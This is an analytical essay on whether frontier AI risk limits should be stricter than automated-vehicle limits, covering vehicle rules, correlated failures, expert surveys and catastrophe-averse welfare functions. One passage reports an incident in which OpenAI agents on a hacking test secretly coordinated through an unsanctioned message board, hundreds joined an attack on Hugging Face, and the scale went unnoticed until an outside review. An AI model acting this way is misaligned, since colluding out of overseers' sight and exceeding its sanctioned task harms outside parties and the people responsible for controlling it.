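# Catastrophe aversion and whether frontier AI limits should be stricter than automated vehicle limits

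## Two kinds of risk and the limits now set on them

Catastrophe aversion is a preference for deaths that occur a few at a time over deaths that occur all in one event, when both dangers kill the same number of people on average. If governments ought to share that preference, they may have a duty to set stricter limits on the most capable AI models than on driverless cars, because a car crash kills a handful of people, while a misused or uncontrolled model might, on some accounts, kill millions. Whether this follows depends on the meaning of a few terms in risk regulation and on what the current rules require.

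An automated vehicle is one whose software does all the driving in the conditions its approval covers, such as certain streets, certain hours or dry weather. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists the main worries about such models as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help with acquiring biological weapons and, more speculatively, loss of human control over the system.

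Regulators measure dangers like these in several ways. Individual risk is the chance that a particular person dies from an activity in a given period. Societal risk is the chance that the activity kills a given number of people in one event. (Koessler and colleagues use "societal risk" more loosely, for any risk to individuals, groups or society as opposed to a company's business risks.) Expected deaths are calculated by multiplying the number of deaths in each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A one in ten chance of killing fifty people therefore has the same expected deaths, five, as the certainty of killing five.

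### The rules for vehicles

Great Britain has a qualitative safety standard for automated vehicles. Section 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the Secretary of State for Transport to write a statement of safety principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles match or exceed the safety of "careful and competent human drivers" and that British roads are safer with them than without. The official copy of the Act still marks the section as prospective, meaning it is not yet in force, and no vehicle can be authorised until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement. The UK government aims to have the necessary secondary legislation in place by the second half of 2027, according to its *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*.

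In June 2026 the Department for Transport put a draft statement out for consultation in *Automated vehicles* (2026). It proposed the lower of the two safety levels that the Act permits, "equivalent to" that of a careful and competent driver. The department argues that such a driver is already safer than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. It also argues that nobody has a measurable definition of a higher level, and that requiring one would delay vehicles that might save lives. It declined to set a numerical target because trial fleets are too small to yield statistically significant results, police collision data are patchy in places, and casualty figures arrive too late to inform authorisation decisions. Officials would instead judge behaviour, such as how well a vehicle anticipates hazards.

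The only number comes from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which requires a manufacturer to show that its driving system is free of "unreasonable risk", meaning a greater risk to occupants and other road users than a manually driven vehicle poses in comparable service. Under point 7.1.1 of Annex II, the manufacturer defines its own acceptance criteria, taking account of accident data, the performance of competently and carefully driven vehicles, and the state of the art. A footnote to that point gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, based on EU accidents involving buses, coaches, trucks and cars. A manufacturer may use a different metric if it can still show that its system is free of unreasonable risk.

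This regulation is in force, in a version consolidated on 24 March 2026. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the text that month but left the footnote unchanged. The amendment made unlimited production possible for automated valet parking. Other driverless vehicles remain under a small-series scheme with a cap of 1,500 registrations per type per year.

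In *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations* (Scientific American, 2024), Steven Shladover calculated from federal statistics that American drivers have a fatal crash about once in 3.6 million hours, or once in 411 years of nonstop driving. The EU figure of one death in ten million hours is nearly three times as strict. The difference is slightly larger when counting deaths instead of crashes, since some fatal crashes kill more than one person.

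The newest rules come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the United Nations body that writes technical rules for vehicles, which adopted a regulation on automated driving systems at its session of 22–26 June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks such rules, lists it as number 185. The draft, as the Department for Transport quoted it a few days before the vote, calls for safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". In March a co-chair of the drafting group told the Forum, according to GlobalAutoRegs, that the text relies less on strict tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe) and monitoring on the road. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* reported that François Guichard, secretary of the responsible working party,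 expects the regulation to enter into force in January 2027. Under the procedure in the notice to parties to the underlying agreement (United Nations, 2026), it will then apply to every party that has not notified its disagreement or its intention not to apply the rules from that date.

Only the EU text is in force, and its number is a suggestion in a footnote. Some critics also consider the human-driver standard too low. Families for Safe Streets, an American organisation of people bereaved or injured in traffic, proposed in June 2026 that before full commercial deployment, vehicles be at least ten times safer than human drivers on average and never worse in any one operating environment. Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* (2026), a sympathetic review by a contributor to the proposal, points out that "competent and careful" human driving is part of a system that killed more than 40,000 people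 on American roads in 2023. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, object to relying on any single net figure. They doubt that the public would accept a fleet that halved total deaths if every victim were a child getting on or off a school bus.

The EU figure is measured in deaths per hour, so it counts three hundred deaths at once from a faulty software update the same as three hundred deaths that happen one at a time. This matters for the comparison with frontier models. The Commission has separate requirements on cyber-security and software updates.

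### The rules for frontier models

Frontier models are subject mainly to capability thresholds. A capability threshold specifies something a model can do, such as giving useful help to somebody building a biological weapon, beyond which the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back. A risk threshold sets a maximum probability for a given severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues cite American aviation, where failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. A model with a dangerous ability poses less risk if few people have access to it, and the risk can grow as more people use it, even if the model doesn't change. A company that releases a model accepts some level of risk, but a capability threshold doesn't specify that level. Koessler and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a 0.01%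 increase in the chance that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. They consider risk thresholds more principled but capability thresholds more usable, because estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. They advise companies to use risk thresholds to help decide where to set capability thresholds, and to rely mainly on capability thresholds when making decisions.

### Fleet A and Model B

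Two imaginary cases isolate the shape of the harm from its average size. Fleet A consists of one million automated vehicles, each driving 3,000 hours a year, a little over eight hours a day. At the EU's indicative rate it causes

1,000,000 × 3,000 × 10⁻⁷ = 300 expected deaths a year.

Model B is a frontier model with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing an event that kills 3 million people:

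1/10,000 × 3,000,000 = 300 expected deaths a year.

Model B's figures are invented. Nobody has measured such a probability for any model, and other pairs of numbers with the same product would work equally well. Fleet A's death rate comes from the regulation, but its size is also invented. Under the cap of 1,500 vehicles a year, registering a million vehicles of a single type would take more than six centuries.

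Suppose that each case endangers the same 60 million people, all of them equally.

| | Fleet A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 300 | 300 |
| Individual risk | 1 in 200,000 a year | 1 in 200,000 a year |
| Deaths in a typical year | about 300 | none |
| Chance in a year of one event that kills a million or more | practically nil, if crashes are independent | 1 in 10,000 |

An inhabitant who cared only about her own survival would have no reason to prefer one to the other, and neither would an official who counted only expected deaths. The two differ only in societal risk. Model B will never kill just 300 people in a year. Over fifty years, it has about a 99.5% chance of killing nobody and about a 0.5% chance of killing millions.

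### Four meanings of "stricter"

A regulator who says Model B must meet a stricter limit than Fleet A could mean any of four things, and some of these can be true without the others.

She might permit the harmful event less often. In this sense, the example already sets a stricter limit on Model B. If each fatal crash kills one person, Fleet A has about 300 fatal events a year and Model B has one in 10,000 years, so Model B's event is three million times rarer. A regulator with no aversion to catastrophe, who cared only about expected deaths, would insist on the same ratio, because the rarer event kills three million times as many people. The aviation limit works in the same way. One in a billion per flight-hour is a hundred times lower than the EU's vehicle figure, but if an aircraft carrying 100 people just meets that limit and each such failure kills everyone aboard, its expected deaths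 from those failures are 10⁻⁷ per hour, the same as the vehicle figure.

She might instead allow fewer expected deaths from Model B than from Fleet A. If Fleet A may cause 300 a year and Model B only 30, the chance of Model B's event has to fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. Catastrophe aversion could lead her to set this lower limit, whereas counting expected deaths alone would not. Most of the disagreement is about this sense of "stricter".

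Or she might demand more spending per death avoided. Suppose a safeguard would halve the danger in either case, avoiding 150 expected deaths a year, and operators must buy any safeguard that costs up to $10 million per expected death avoided. Each operator would then have to pay up to $1.5 billion a year for it. Raising the rate to $50 million for Model B alone would require its operator to pay up to $7.5 billion a year. (These sums are also illustrative.) If Model B's danger is cheap to reduce and Fleet A's is expensive, a single rate will leave Model B with far fewer expected deaths, even without any special concern for catastrophes.

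The last possibility is a heavier burden of proof, which keeps the permitted level the same but requires better evidence that the developer has met it. Fleet A can produce this evidence by driving. If its true rate were 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour or worse, it would have at most a 5% chance of getting through thirty million hours without a death, and it drives that many hours in under four days. Establishing Model B's risk of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence from its record alone would take about 30,000 years of operation without a catastrophe. Its evidence therefore has to come from tests, models of how the harm might come about, or expert judgment, and somebody must decide who bears the consequences when that evidence is inconclusive.

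Existing vehicle fleets are closer to Model B's position than Fleet A's size suggests. Waymo, the leading American operator of driverless taxis, had reported more than 220 million driverless miles by July 2026, with 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human benchmarks, according to Changing Lanes. But American roads see roughly one death per hundred million vehicle-miles, so human drivers would have caused only about two deaths over that distance. That is too few to compare fatality rates with much confidence, and the British case against a numerical target rested partly on this problem.

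### The argument and the rival reading

The argument for stricter frontier limits is an appeal to consistency. It has four premises.

1. The harms differ in shape. Vehicles kill a few people at a time in separate events, whereas a frontier model could, rarely, kill a great many at once or do damage that nobody can undo.
2. Bunched or irreversible harm deserves a tighter limit than the same expected harm spread out and recoverable.
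3. The vehicle limit is a sound reference, about as strict as a limit on spread-out harm should be.
4. Frontier models may bring greater benefits than automated vehicles, but those benefits do not cancel the difference.

On this argument, a consistent society should allow fewer expected deaths from frontier models than from vehicles. Anyone who accepts it still has to decide what counts as one activity. The EU figure is a rate per hour, so it allows a fleet twice the size to kill twice as many people. Model B's figure is for a single model, and ten such models would bring 3,000 expected deaths a year.

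The first premise is a factual claim that could be wrong about either vehicles or models. Vehicles that run the same software might crash together, and the chance of a catastrophe from a model might be far lower than the example assumes. The second premise is moral, and the argument depends mostly on it, since anybody who rejects it will see nothing to explain when both figures are 300. It also combines two ideas that need separate defences. A country of 60 million could still recover from three million deaths, appalling as they would be, so an argument about irreversible harm may not apply to Model B.

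Without the third premise, the argument doesn't show which limit should change. The other three show at most that the two limits should stand in a certain relation, which a society could achieve by relaxing the vehicle limit and leaving frontier models alone. The present vehicle rules support the third premise rather weakly. They base the limit on what human drivers already do or on existing accident data, and it isn't obvious that people would choose the level of risk they have inherited. A frontier model also has no careful and competent human counterpart to compare it with.

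Benefits make the fourth premise harder to defend. Koessler and colleagues treat them as the key consideration in choosing how much risk to accept, and part of a vehicle's benefit, like its harm, can be counted in lives. At Shladover's American rate, human drivers would have about 830 fatal crashes in the three billion hours that Fleet A drives in a year. If Fleet A replaces those drivers, it causes 300 deaths but prevents more than 800. Model B's expected deaths are not automatically offset in this way. Its benefits might be much larger, in medicine for instance, but they would need a separate estimate, and the fourth premise in effect assumes the result.

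On the rival reading, the two sets of limits are inconsistent, but the strict vehicle limit is the anomaly and should be loosened. Shladover, an engineer who has worked on transport technology for more than fifty years, defends a third position, that vehicles are rightly treated more strictly. He writes that driving software must meet "much higher standards of accuracy and dependability" than large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because its mistakes endanger passengers and everyone else on the road.

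His comparison, written in early 2024, covers only language models that support desktop and phone apps. He did not discuss models that might contribute to mass death. He based his ranking on the harm that an error can do, and the same reasoning would favour putting the stricter limit on a model like B. His position also offers little support for looser vehicle rules, since he wants American regulators to require reports of every crash and near miss, audited safety management, and an approved safety case before any driverless vehicle goes into service.

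## Whether vehicle harms are independent and frontier model harms correlated

The argument's first premise, that vehicles kill a few people at a time while a frontier model could kill a great many at once, depends on an assumption about statistical independence. Two harms are independent when learning that one has happened doesn't change the probability of the other, and positively correlated when it raises that probability. A burst tyre in Leeds doesn't make a crash in Bristol more likely, but if a bad software update sends a car through a red light in Leeds, that is strong evidence that a car in Bristol which installed the update the same night will fail too.

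### How correlation changes the yearly total

Suppose each of the N vehicles in a fleet causes one death in a year with probability p and otherwise causes none. The correlation between any two vehicles is ρ (rho), which is 0 if their outcomes are independent and 1 if their outcomes are always the same. The probability that both vehicles in a given pair cause a death is p² + ρp(1 − p), a formula that *Model Risk in Credit Risk* (2019) states for any two yes-or-no events with the same probability.

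The expected total is Np whatever the correlation. What changes is the variance, the average squared distance between a year's total and the expected one. Each vehicle contributes p(1 − p) to it, and each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs adds ρp(1 − p), so

Variance of total deaths = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

(*Sums of Possibly Associated Bernoulli Variables* (2014) derives the version for variables with a variance of one.) The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is easier to interpret because it is measured in deaths.

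For Fleet A, the imaginary million vehicles with 300 expected deaths a year, p is 0.0003. If the vehicles are independent, the standard deviation is about 17, and roughly 95 years in 100 will have between 266 and 334 deaths. If ρ, the correlation between any two vehicles, is 0.001, the standard deviation is about 550. This small correlation has a large effect because each vehicle is correlated with 999,999 others. If you learned that one particular vehicle had killed somebody this year, you would expect about 1,300 of the others to have done so too, instead of 300.

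Model B has a standard deviation of 3,000,000 × √(0.0001 × 0.9999), or about 30,000. The same formula gives this answer if N is the 3 million victims, p is 1 in 10,000 and ρ is 1. The correlation ρ is 1 because either all the victims die or none do.

| | Expected deaths a year | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet A, ρ = 0 | 300 | about 17 |
| Fleet A, ρ = 0.001 | 300 | about 550 |
| Fleet A, ρ = 1 | 300 | about 17,000 |
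| Model B | 300 | about 30,000 |

With perfect correlation, Fleet A would have a 3 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million people and would otherwise kill nobody. Its risk would be much like Model B's, except that Fleet A's event would be smaller and happen more often.

Two fleets with the same standard deviation can have very different worst years, which matters a great deal to someone worried about catastrophes. One fleet might have about 117 deaths in an ordinary year and a one in ten chance each year of a bad software version that adds 1,800. Another might have about 283 deaths in an ordinary year and a one in a thousand chance each year of a disaster that adds 17,000. Both average 300 deaths a year with a standard deviation of about 550, so ρ is 0.001 in each case.

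Existing fleets are too small to reveal a correlation of this size in a few years of records. Waymo has more than 4,000 vehicles, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of reporting by Fast Company. A fleet of 4,000 with Fleet A's hours and death rate would have 1.2 expected deaths a year, and raising ρ from 0 to 0.001 would raise the standard deviation only from about 1.1 to 2.4. In a fleet of a million, the same correlation would multiply the standard deviation by more than thirty.

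### Common causes in vehicle fleets

A common-cause failure happens when one fault, attack or decision makes many units fail together. Driverless fleets could fail this way because their vehicles may run the same software and depend on the same data connections, remote staff and city power supply.

The best-documented case happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about a third of the city, including traffic lights. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff before proceeding. The vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to a company statement quoted in *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (Cyprus Mail, 2026), but confirmation requests spiked, staff fell behind, and vehicles waited in the road. *San Francisco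 leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials, citing Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Waymo had only a little over 800 vehicles in the Bay Area at the time, according to *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* (Jacobs), so many must have stopped more than once.

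The harm officials described was obstruction. At least three vehicles got in the way of emergency services, according to the county transportation authority, SFCTA. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times. Philip Koopman, whose objection to single net safety figures came up earlier, told the reporters that regulators should now demand proof that operators can handle an earthquake. His worry is reasonable because a stalled car does the most damage when other things in the city have also failed, and people injured in an earthquake would need ambulances to get through the same streets.

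Baidu's Apollo Go service had a similar failure in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, when at least 100 of its robotaxis stopped in the road after what police called a "system failure", according to GDN Online. The police reported no injuries, although some passengers hesitated to get out into heavy traffic. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang Zhen, 2026) reports that passengers waited for hours and that online videos showed other traffic running into the back of some cars. China then suspended new robotaxi licences (Semafor, *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure*, 2026). On a smaller scale, about a dozen Waymo vehicles got stuck in San Francisco's crowds and road closures on 4 July 2026, and some ran out of battery. *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (SlashGear, 2026) reported no injuries, though one car caught fire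 after driving over fireworks.

Software recalls are evidence of shared faults. Waymo issued one in December 2025 because some vehicles illegally passed stopped school buses. In May 2026 it recalled 3,791 driving systems, nearly its whole fleet, because the software might slow for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it, according to the recall notice from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026). An empty vehicle's trip into a flooded road prompted the recall, according to ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026). In June Waymo recalled its software again, over its handling of construction zones. It had already restricted freeway driving, and began to lift the restriction on 25 June, nine days after it started installing an update, according to NHTSA's report on that recall.

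None of this comes close to mass death, for fairly general reasons. For a fleet to kill thousands of people in one event, the vehicles would need to share a fault, meet its trigger at about the same time, and fail in a way that kills. The recalled vehicles shared a fault, but floods and roadworks are local, so crashes would have happened one by one and the operator could have acted after the first few. In San Francisco the vehicles met the trigger simultaneously, but they failed by stopping. Stopping isn't always safe, as the ambulance crew found, but it is far safer than accelerating.

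A bad update or a remote attack could in principle meet all three conditions. An attacker who controlled many vehicles would choose when to act and wouldn't make them stop. The number of deaths would depend on how many vehicles the attacker could command, how long the commands kept working and how many vehicles hit somebody. As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose the attacker reached 100,000 of Fleet A's vehicles and one in ten killed one person. That would kill 10,000 people, far more than any ordinary crash. The 17,000-death disaster described above would require about one in 58 of the fleet's million vehicles to kill somebody. To kill 3 million people, as Model B's event does, all million vehicles would have to kill three people each.

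Fixing one common cause of failure may sometimes create another. After the blackout, Waymo told San Francisco's supervisors that it could now send an instruction to every vehicle during a regional outage, so that the vehicles no longer need to ask remote staff about dark signals. This should prevent a repeat of the December queue, but a mistaken instruction could also reach the whole fleet, which is a reason to test the channel as carefully as the driving software.

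### Why frontier harms might be correlated

All users of a particular model use copies of the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves, so a weakness in one copy is present in the others. Different companies also build products on the same base model, so their products can share a flaw. And a developer can release a model to all its users within days, before anyone has seen much of what it does in practice.

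All of these have counterparts in vehicles, which also run identical software and receive updates together. They don't by themselves make a frontier model resemble Model B. If a model gives a million people the same bad medical advice, it causes many separate harms to separate people, much like crashes. The total could be terrible, but the developer might notice the early cases and correct the model before most of the harm was done.

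Model B's event needs harm that keeps growing after the model has given its help. Suppose one person uses a model's help to make a pathogen, and the disease then passes from person to person. Dangerous help from one copy of the model is enough, and most of the victims may never have used it. Their deaths are correlated because they depend on the same outbreak. Malicious code that copies itself between computers could spread in a similar way, though the number of deaths would depend on which systems it disabled. A car crash can block a street or start a fire, but it has no comparable way to spread from city to city.

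This route to catastrophe has many steps, and each could fail. The person has to want to kill, get past the model's safeguards, obtain materials and succeed in the laboratory, and the outbreak has to spread faster than the response can contain it. But one success may be enough to cause a catastrophe, and releasing a model widely gives more people the chance to try.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI experts, points out that a single model can enable cyberattacks, generate disinformation and speed up weapons development, so a safeguard on the model can reduce several risks together. This also makes failures correlated, because several risks rise at once if someone finds a way around the safeguard.

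An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence that AI agents, systems in which a model pursues a task by itself over many steps, can fail together. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a difficult hacking test, and each was supposed to work independently. About 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though the attack killed nobody. People had believed that only one or two agents were responsible until the research institute METR conducted an outside review, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

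Anyone who modelled 20,000 agents as independent, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking an outside company, would have expected two attackers and considered seven hundred practically impossible. Agents' failures can be correlated even when the agents are meant to work separately.

It is harder to say how far the incident generalises. About 58% of the agents in contact joined the attack, but even 700 attackers are at most 3.5% of the 20,000 or more agents that OpenAI ran. The agents were also communicating. One set up the board and passed its accumulated work to a successor, which assigned jobs to others. The incident is therefore better evidence that agents can coordinate than that isolated copies of a model will all make the same bad choice. A single incident is also not enough to estimate ρ, and an attack on a company's computers is very different from mass death.

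### What experts say about the chance of catastrophe

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study, a survey in which experts give estimates, see one another's answers and reasons, and revise. Of the 272 people recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds, which took place in September 2025. For each of 24 kinds of AI risk, experts who claimed relevant knowledge divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the following five years.

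The full scale, published by MIT FutureTech, covers ten areas of harm. These are its levels for physical harm and financial loss:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion |
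| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more |

The experts estimated on average that, without new safeguards, AI with dangerous capabilities had a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%). Their estimates were 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks and 18.0% for the concentration of power, and 18 of the 24 risks had estimates of at least 10%. With "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the dangers, the estimates for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks both fell to 12%, and every estimate was still at least 5%.

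A 21% chance over five years is about 4.6% a year if the chance is the same each year, more than 400 times Model B's 1 in 10,000. But the survey's numbers are not estimates of the chance that a frontier model will kill a million people, because an expert could assign points to "catastrophic" for a financial loss of $100 billion or a global collapse of democracy, with no deaths. The researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. An expert who added up five years of such losses would get more than $50 billion, over half the new threshold. The survey also asked about AI in general, including its effects on employment and the environment, whereas Model B is a single model.

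There are reasons to doubt the numbers even as estimates of what the survey asked. The respondents were specialists in AI risk with no demonstrated record of accurate forecasting, and some had volunteered. Each rated only the risks they knew about, which may be the ones they found most alarming. As few as 34 people rated some risks. Respondents disagreed most about the extremes, where there is little or no past experience to draw on. The paper describes the percentages as summaries of belief and warns against treating them as real-world frequencies.

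The paper cites forecasting tournaments in which the estimated chance of catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. The tournaments used a much higher death threshold than the survey, 800 million in the paper's example, so their results don't directly contradict it. Spread over five years, that range is 1 in 50,000 to about 1 in 1,400 a year. Model B's invented probability falls within it, although the tournaments' event is more than 250 times larger than Model B's. I would not treat this as support for Model B's number, but it makes the model seem less far-fetched.

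Combining the survey's figures as though the risks were independent would also be a mistake. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give about an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe in five years. If the same few scenarios account for most of the estimated probability across categories, the chance could be little more than 21.5%, the figure for the largest single risk. The survey didn't include a question on this combined probability, and the paper notes that catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap, since "dangerous capabilities" includes weapons development and hacking.

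The study does support the claim that many people who work on AI risk take the possibility of a very large harm seriously, though they disagree widely about its probability. This is some reason to reject an estimate of zero, but not enough to set a numerical limit.

### A difference of degree, with one exception

Model B is also misleading because it does no harm in a typical year, whereas real models cause frequent small harms. The survey's categories include fraud, discrimination, loss of privacy and false information that leads people into bad decisions. Unsafe reliance on AI ranked twentieth of the 24 risks by severity, but eighth when the experts chose the risks that most concerned them. A frontier model is therefore closer to Fleet A and Model B combined, because it causes everyday harms that a regulator can count and could cause a catastrophe whose risk she has to estimate.

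Automated vehicles and frontier models both pose a mix of independent and correlated harms, so they differ in correlation only by degree. Most vehicle deaths come from separate crashes, but shared software and remote control leave some chance of many deaths at once, and a given correlation between crashes matters more as fleets grow.

The most people a single event can kill comes closest to a difference in kind between vehicles and frontier models. A fleet can directly kill only people in or near its vehicles, and a regulator can lower that maximum by limiting how many vehicles share one system. A pathogen made with a model's help can keep spreading without any more copies of the model, so limiting the number of copies doesn't limit the number of deaths. This difference applies only to models that can give serious help with harms that spread.

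The first premise therefore holds only in a narrower form, which doesn't separate the two technologies neatly. If deaths that occur together deserve a tighter limit, that limit should also cover a software update that reaches a million cars at once. The same reasoning doesn't justify being stricter about a chatbot's everyday mistakes than about ordinary crashes.

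## Catastrophe aversion as a moral principle

The argument's second premise is that many deaths at once warrant a stricter limit than the same number spread across separate accidents. This premise needs a defence, because a person who dies in a disaster loses no more than a person who dies alone in a car crash.

### Aversion, neutrality and acceptance

In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich (2016) define catastrophe aversion using the mean-preserving spread, a change that moves probability from the middle of a distribution towards its ends without altering the average. For example, a coin toss between no deaths and ten is a mean-preserving spread of five certain deaths. They call one distribution of deaths more catastrophic than another if it is a mean-preserving spread of the other. A catastrophe-averse planner prefers the less catastrophic distribution, a catastrophe-accepting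 planner prefers the more catastrophic one, and a neutral planner is indifferent.

In symbols, let D and D′ be the uncertain numbers of deaths from two activities with the same expected deaths. D is more catastrophic than D′ if

E[f(D)] ≥ E[f(D′)] for every convex function f.

A convex harm function is one in which each further death adds at least as much harm as the one before, so D must have at least as much expected harm on every function of that kind. (Rheinberger and Treich write the same condition with concave functions and the inequality reversed.)

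This definition considers only the number of deaths, not who dies, where, or from what cause, and it sets no size at which an accident becomes a catastrophe. It also can't rank some pairs of risks. The two fleets described earlier, one with a fairly common software fault and the other with a rare disaster, both had a standard deviation of about 550 deaths. The definition can't rank them because a more catastrophic distribution always has a larger variance, so catastrophe-averse planners could disagree about which fleet is worse.

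They would all agree about Fleet A and Model B. Model B kills either nobody or 3 million people. Fleet A's yearly total always falls between those two numbers, since it can't exceed a million if no vehicle kills more than one person. Model B is therefore a mean-preserving spread of Fleet A, however correlated the vehicles are.

The US President and Vice President do not travel together, which is a familiar example of catastrophe aversion. Suppose any flight has a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing, an unrealistically high figure that keeps the arithmetic easy. If they share an aircraft, the chance that both die is 1 in 1,000. If they fly separately, that chance falls to 1 in a million, but the chance that exactly one dies is nearly 2 in 1,000. Expected deaths are 0.002 in both cases, but sharing an aircraft is more catastrophic because it makes losing both more likely.

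Rheinberger and Treich quote a 1968 example from the economist Thomas Schelling in which the more catastrophic arrangement seems better. A family of four must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective, but nobody knows which. If they each take a different aircraft, exactly one of them will die. If they fly together, they have a one in four chance of all dying and otherwise all live. Each person's chance of survival and the expected number of deaths are the same either way. Schelling thought it should be possible to persuade them to fly together, because this nearly removes the prospect of bereavement.

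The deciding factor in both examples is an effect on people who survive. The Vice President can take over if the President dies, so losing both is more than twice as bad for the country as losing one. If the family splits up, three people are left grieving. Neither example shows that a planner should care about bunching once she has counted the effects on survivors.

### How much worse Model B becomes

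The definition gives the direction of a preference but not its strength. For that, economists often use the harm function d^γ, where d is the number of deaths and γ, the aversion exponent, is above 1 for an averse planner, 1 for a neutral one and below 1 for an accepting one. (In two of the survey studies that Rheinberger and Treich review, most participants' choices implied an exponent below 1.)

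Suppose a planner applies the function to each accident separately. Fleet A has about 300 fatal accidents a year that kill one person each, and 1^γ is always 1, so its harm is 300 whatever the exponent. Model B's expected harm is

1/10,000 × 3,000,000^γ = 300 × 3,000,000^(γ−1),

which is 3,000,000^(γ−1) times Fleet A's.

She could instead apply the function to total deaths in a year. Fleet A's harm is then about 300^γ, and Model B's is 10,000^(γ−1) times as large.

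| γ | Model B's harm relative to Fleet A's, by accident | Relative harm, by yearly total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | about 1/20 | about 1/6 |
| 1 | equal | equal |
| 1.2 | about 20 times | about 6 times |
| 1.5 | about 1,700 times | 100 times |
| 2 | 3 million times | about 10,000 times |

Small changes in γ have large effects because the exponent acts on a number as big as 3 million. If γ is 1.2, a planner who wanted the same harm from both activities, and applied the exponent to the deaths in each accident, would permit Model B about 15 expected deaths a year against Fleet A's 300. If she applied it to each year's total deaths instead, she would permit Model B about 48. The ratio between the two limits is smaller with yearly totals because 300 separate crashes that each kill one person then count the same as one crash that kills 300.

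The one-year period is also arbitrary. Over fifty years, Fleet A kills about 15,000 people and Model B has about a 1 in 200 chance of killing 3 million, so the ratio at γ = 1.2 falls to about 3. Shorter periods move the ratio back towards 20, because Fleet A rarely causes two deaths within the same few minutes.

Rheinberger and Treich define their three attitudes over the total number of deaths in a population, which suits counting total deaths better than counting deaths per accident, but they don't specify a period. Counting deaths per accident makes sense if the worry is about hospitals and emergency services, which can cope with a steady flow of victims but not with a sudden rush. But somebody has to decide where one accident ends and another begins. If Model B's event were an outbreak that killed 30,000 people in each of 100 cities, counting it as a hundred accidents instead of one would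 cut its calculated harm by a factor of about 2.5 at γ = 1.2, even though the same number of people would die. So a proposal to be "20 times stricter" with catastrophes means little until its author specifies whether deaths are counted per accident or in total over some period.

### What different welfare functions imply

A social welfare function is a formula that combines the wellbeing of everyone in a society into one number, so that a planner can rank policies. Rheinberger and Treich compare several of them on an example that goes back to the economist Peter Diamond. A coin toss decides which of two people, here called Ann and Bob, will live. Utility, a measure of wellbeing, is 1 for living and 0 for dying.

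| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | both live | both die |
| Opposite fates | only Ann lives | only Bob lives |
| Fixed victim | only Ann lives | only Ann lives |

The expected number of deaths is one in every row. Shared fate is the most catastrophic arrangement because it can kill two people, while the others always kill exactly one. Fixed victim is unfair to Bob in a way the others aren't, since he has no chance of living.

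A utilitarian adds up everyone's expected utility. Ann and Bob each have ½ under Shared fate and Opposite fates, while Ann has 1 and Bob has 0 under Fixed victim. The sum is 1 in all three cases, so the utilitarian is indifferent among them.

Prioritarians give extra weight to people who are worse off by applying a concave function, such as the square root, to each person's utility before adding. An ex ante prioritarian applies it to each person's expected utility before the coin lands. Shared fate and Opposite fates each score √½ + √½, about 1.41, and Fixed victim scores √1 + √0, which is 1. She objects to Fixed victim because Bob has no chance, but she is indifferent between Shared fate and Opposite fates. An ex post prioritarian applies the square root to what each person ends up with and then averages over heads and tails. Shared fate scores 2 on heads and 0 on tails, for an average of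 1, and the other arrangements score 1 either way.

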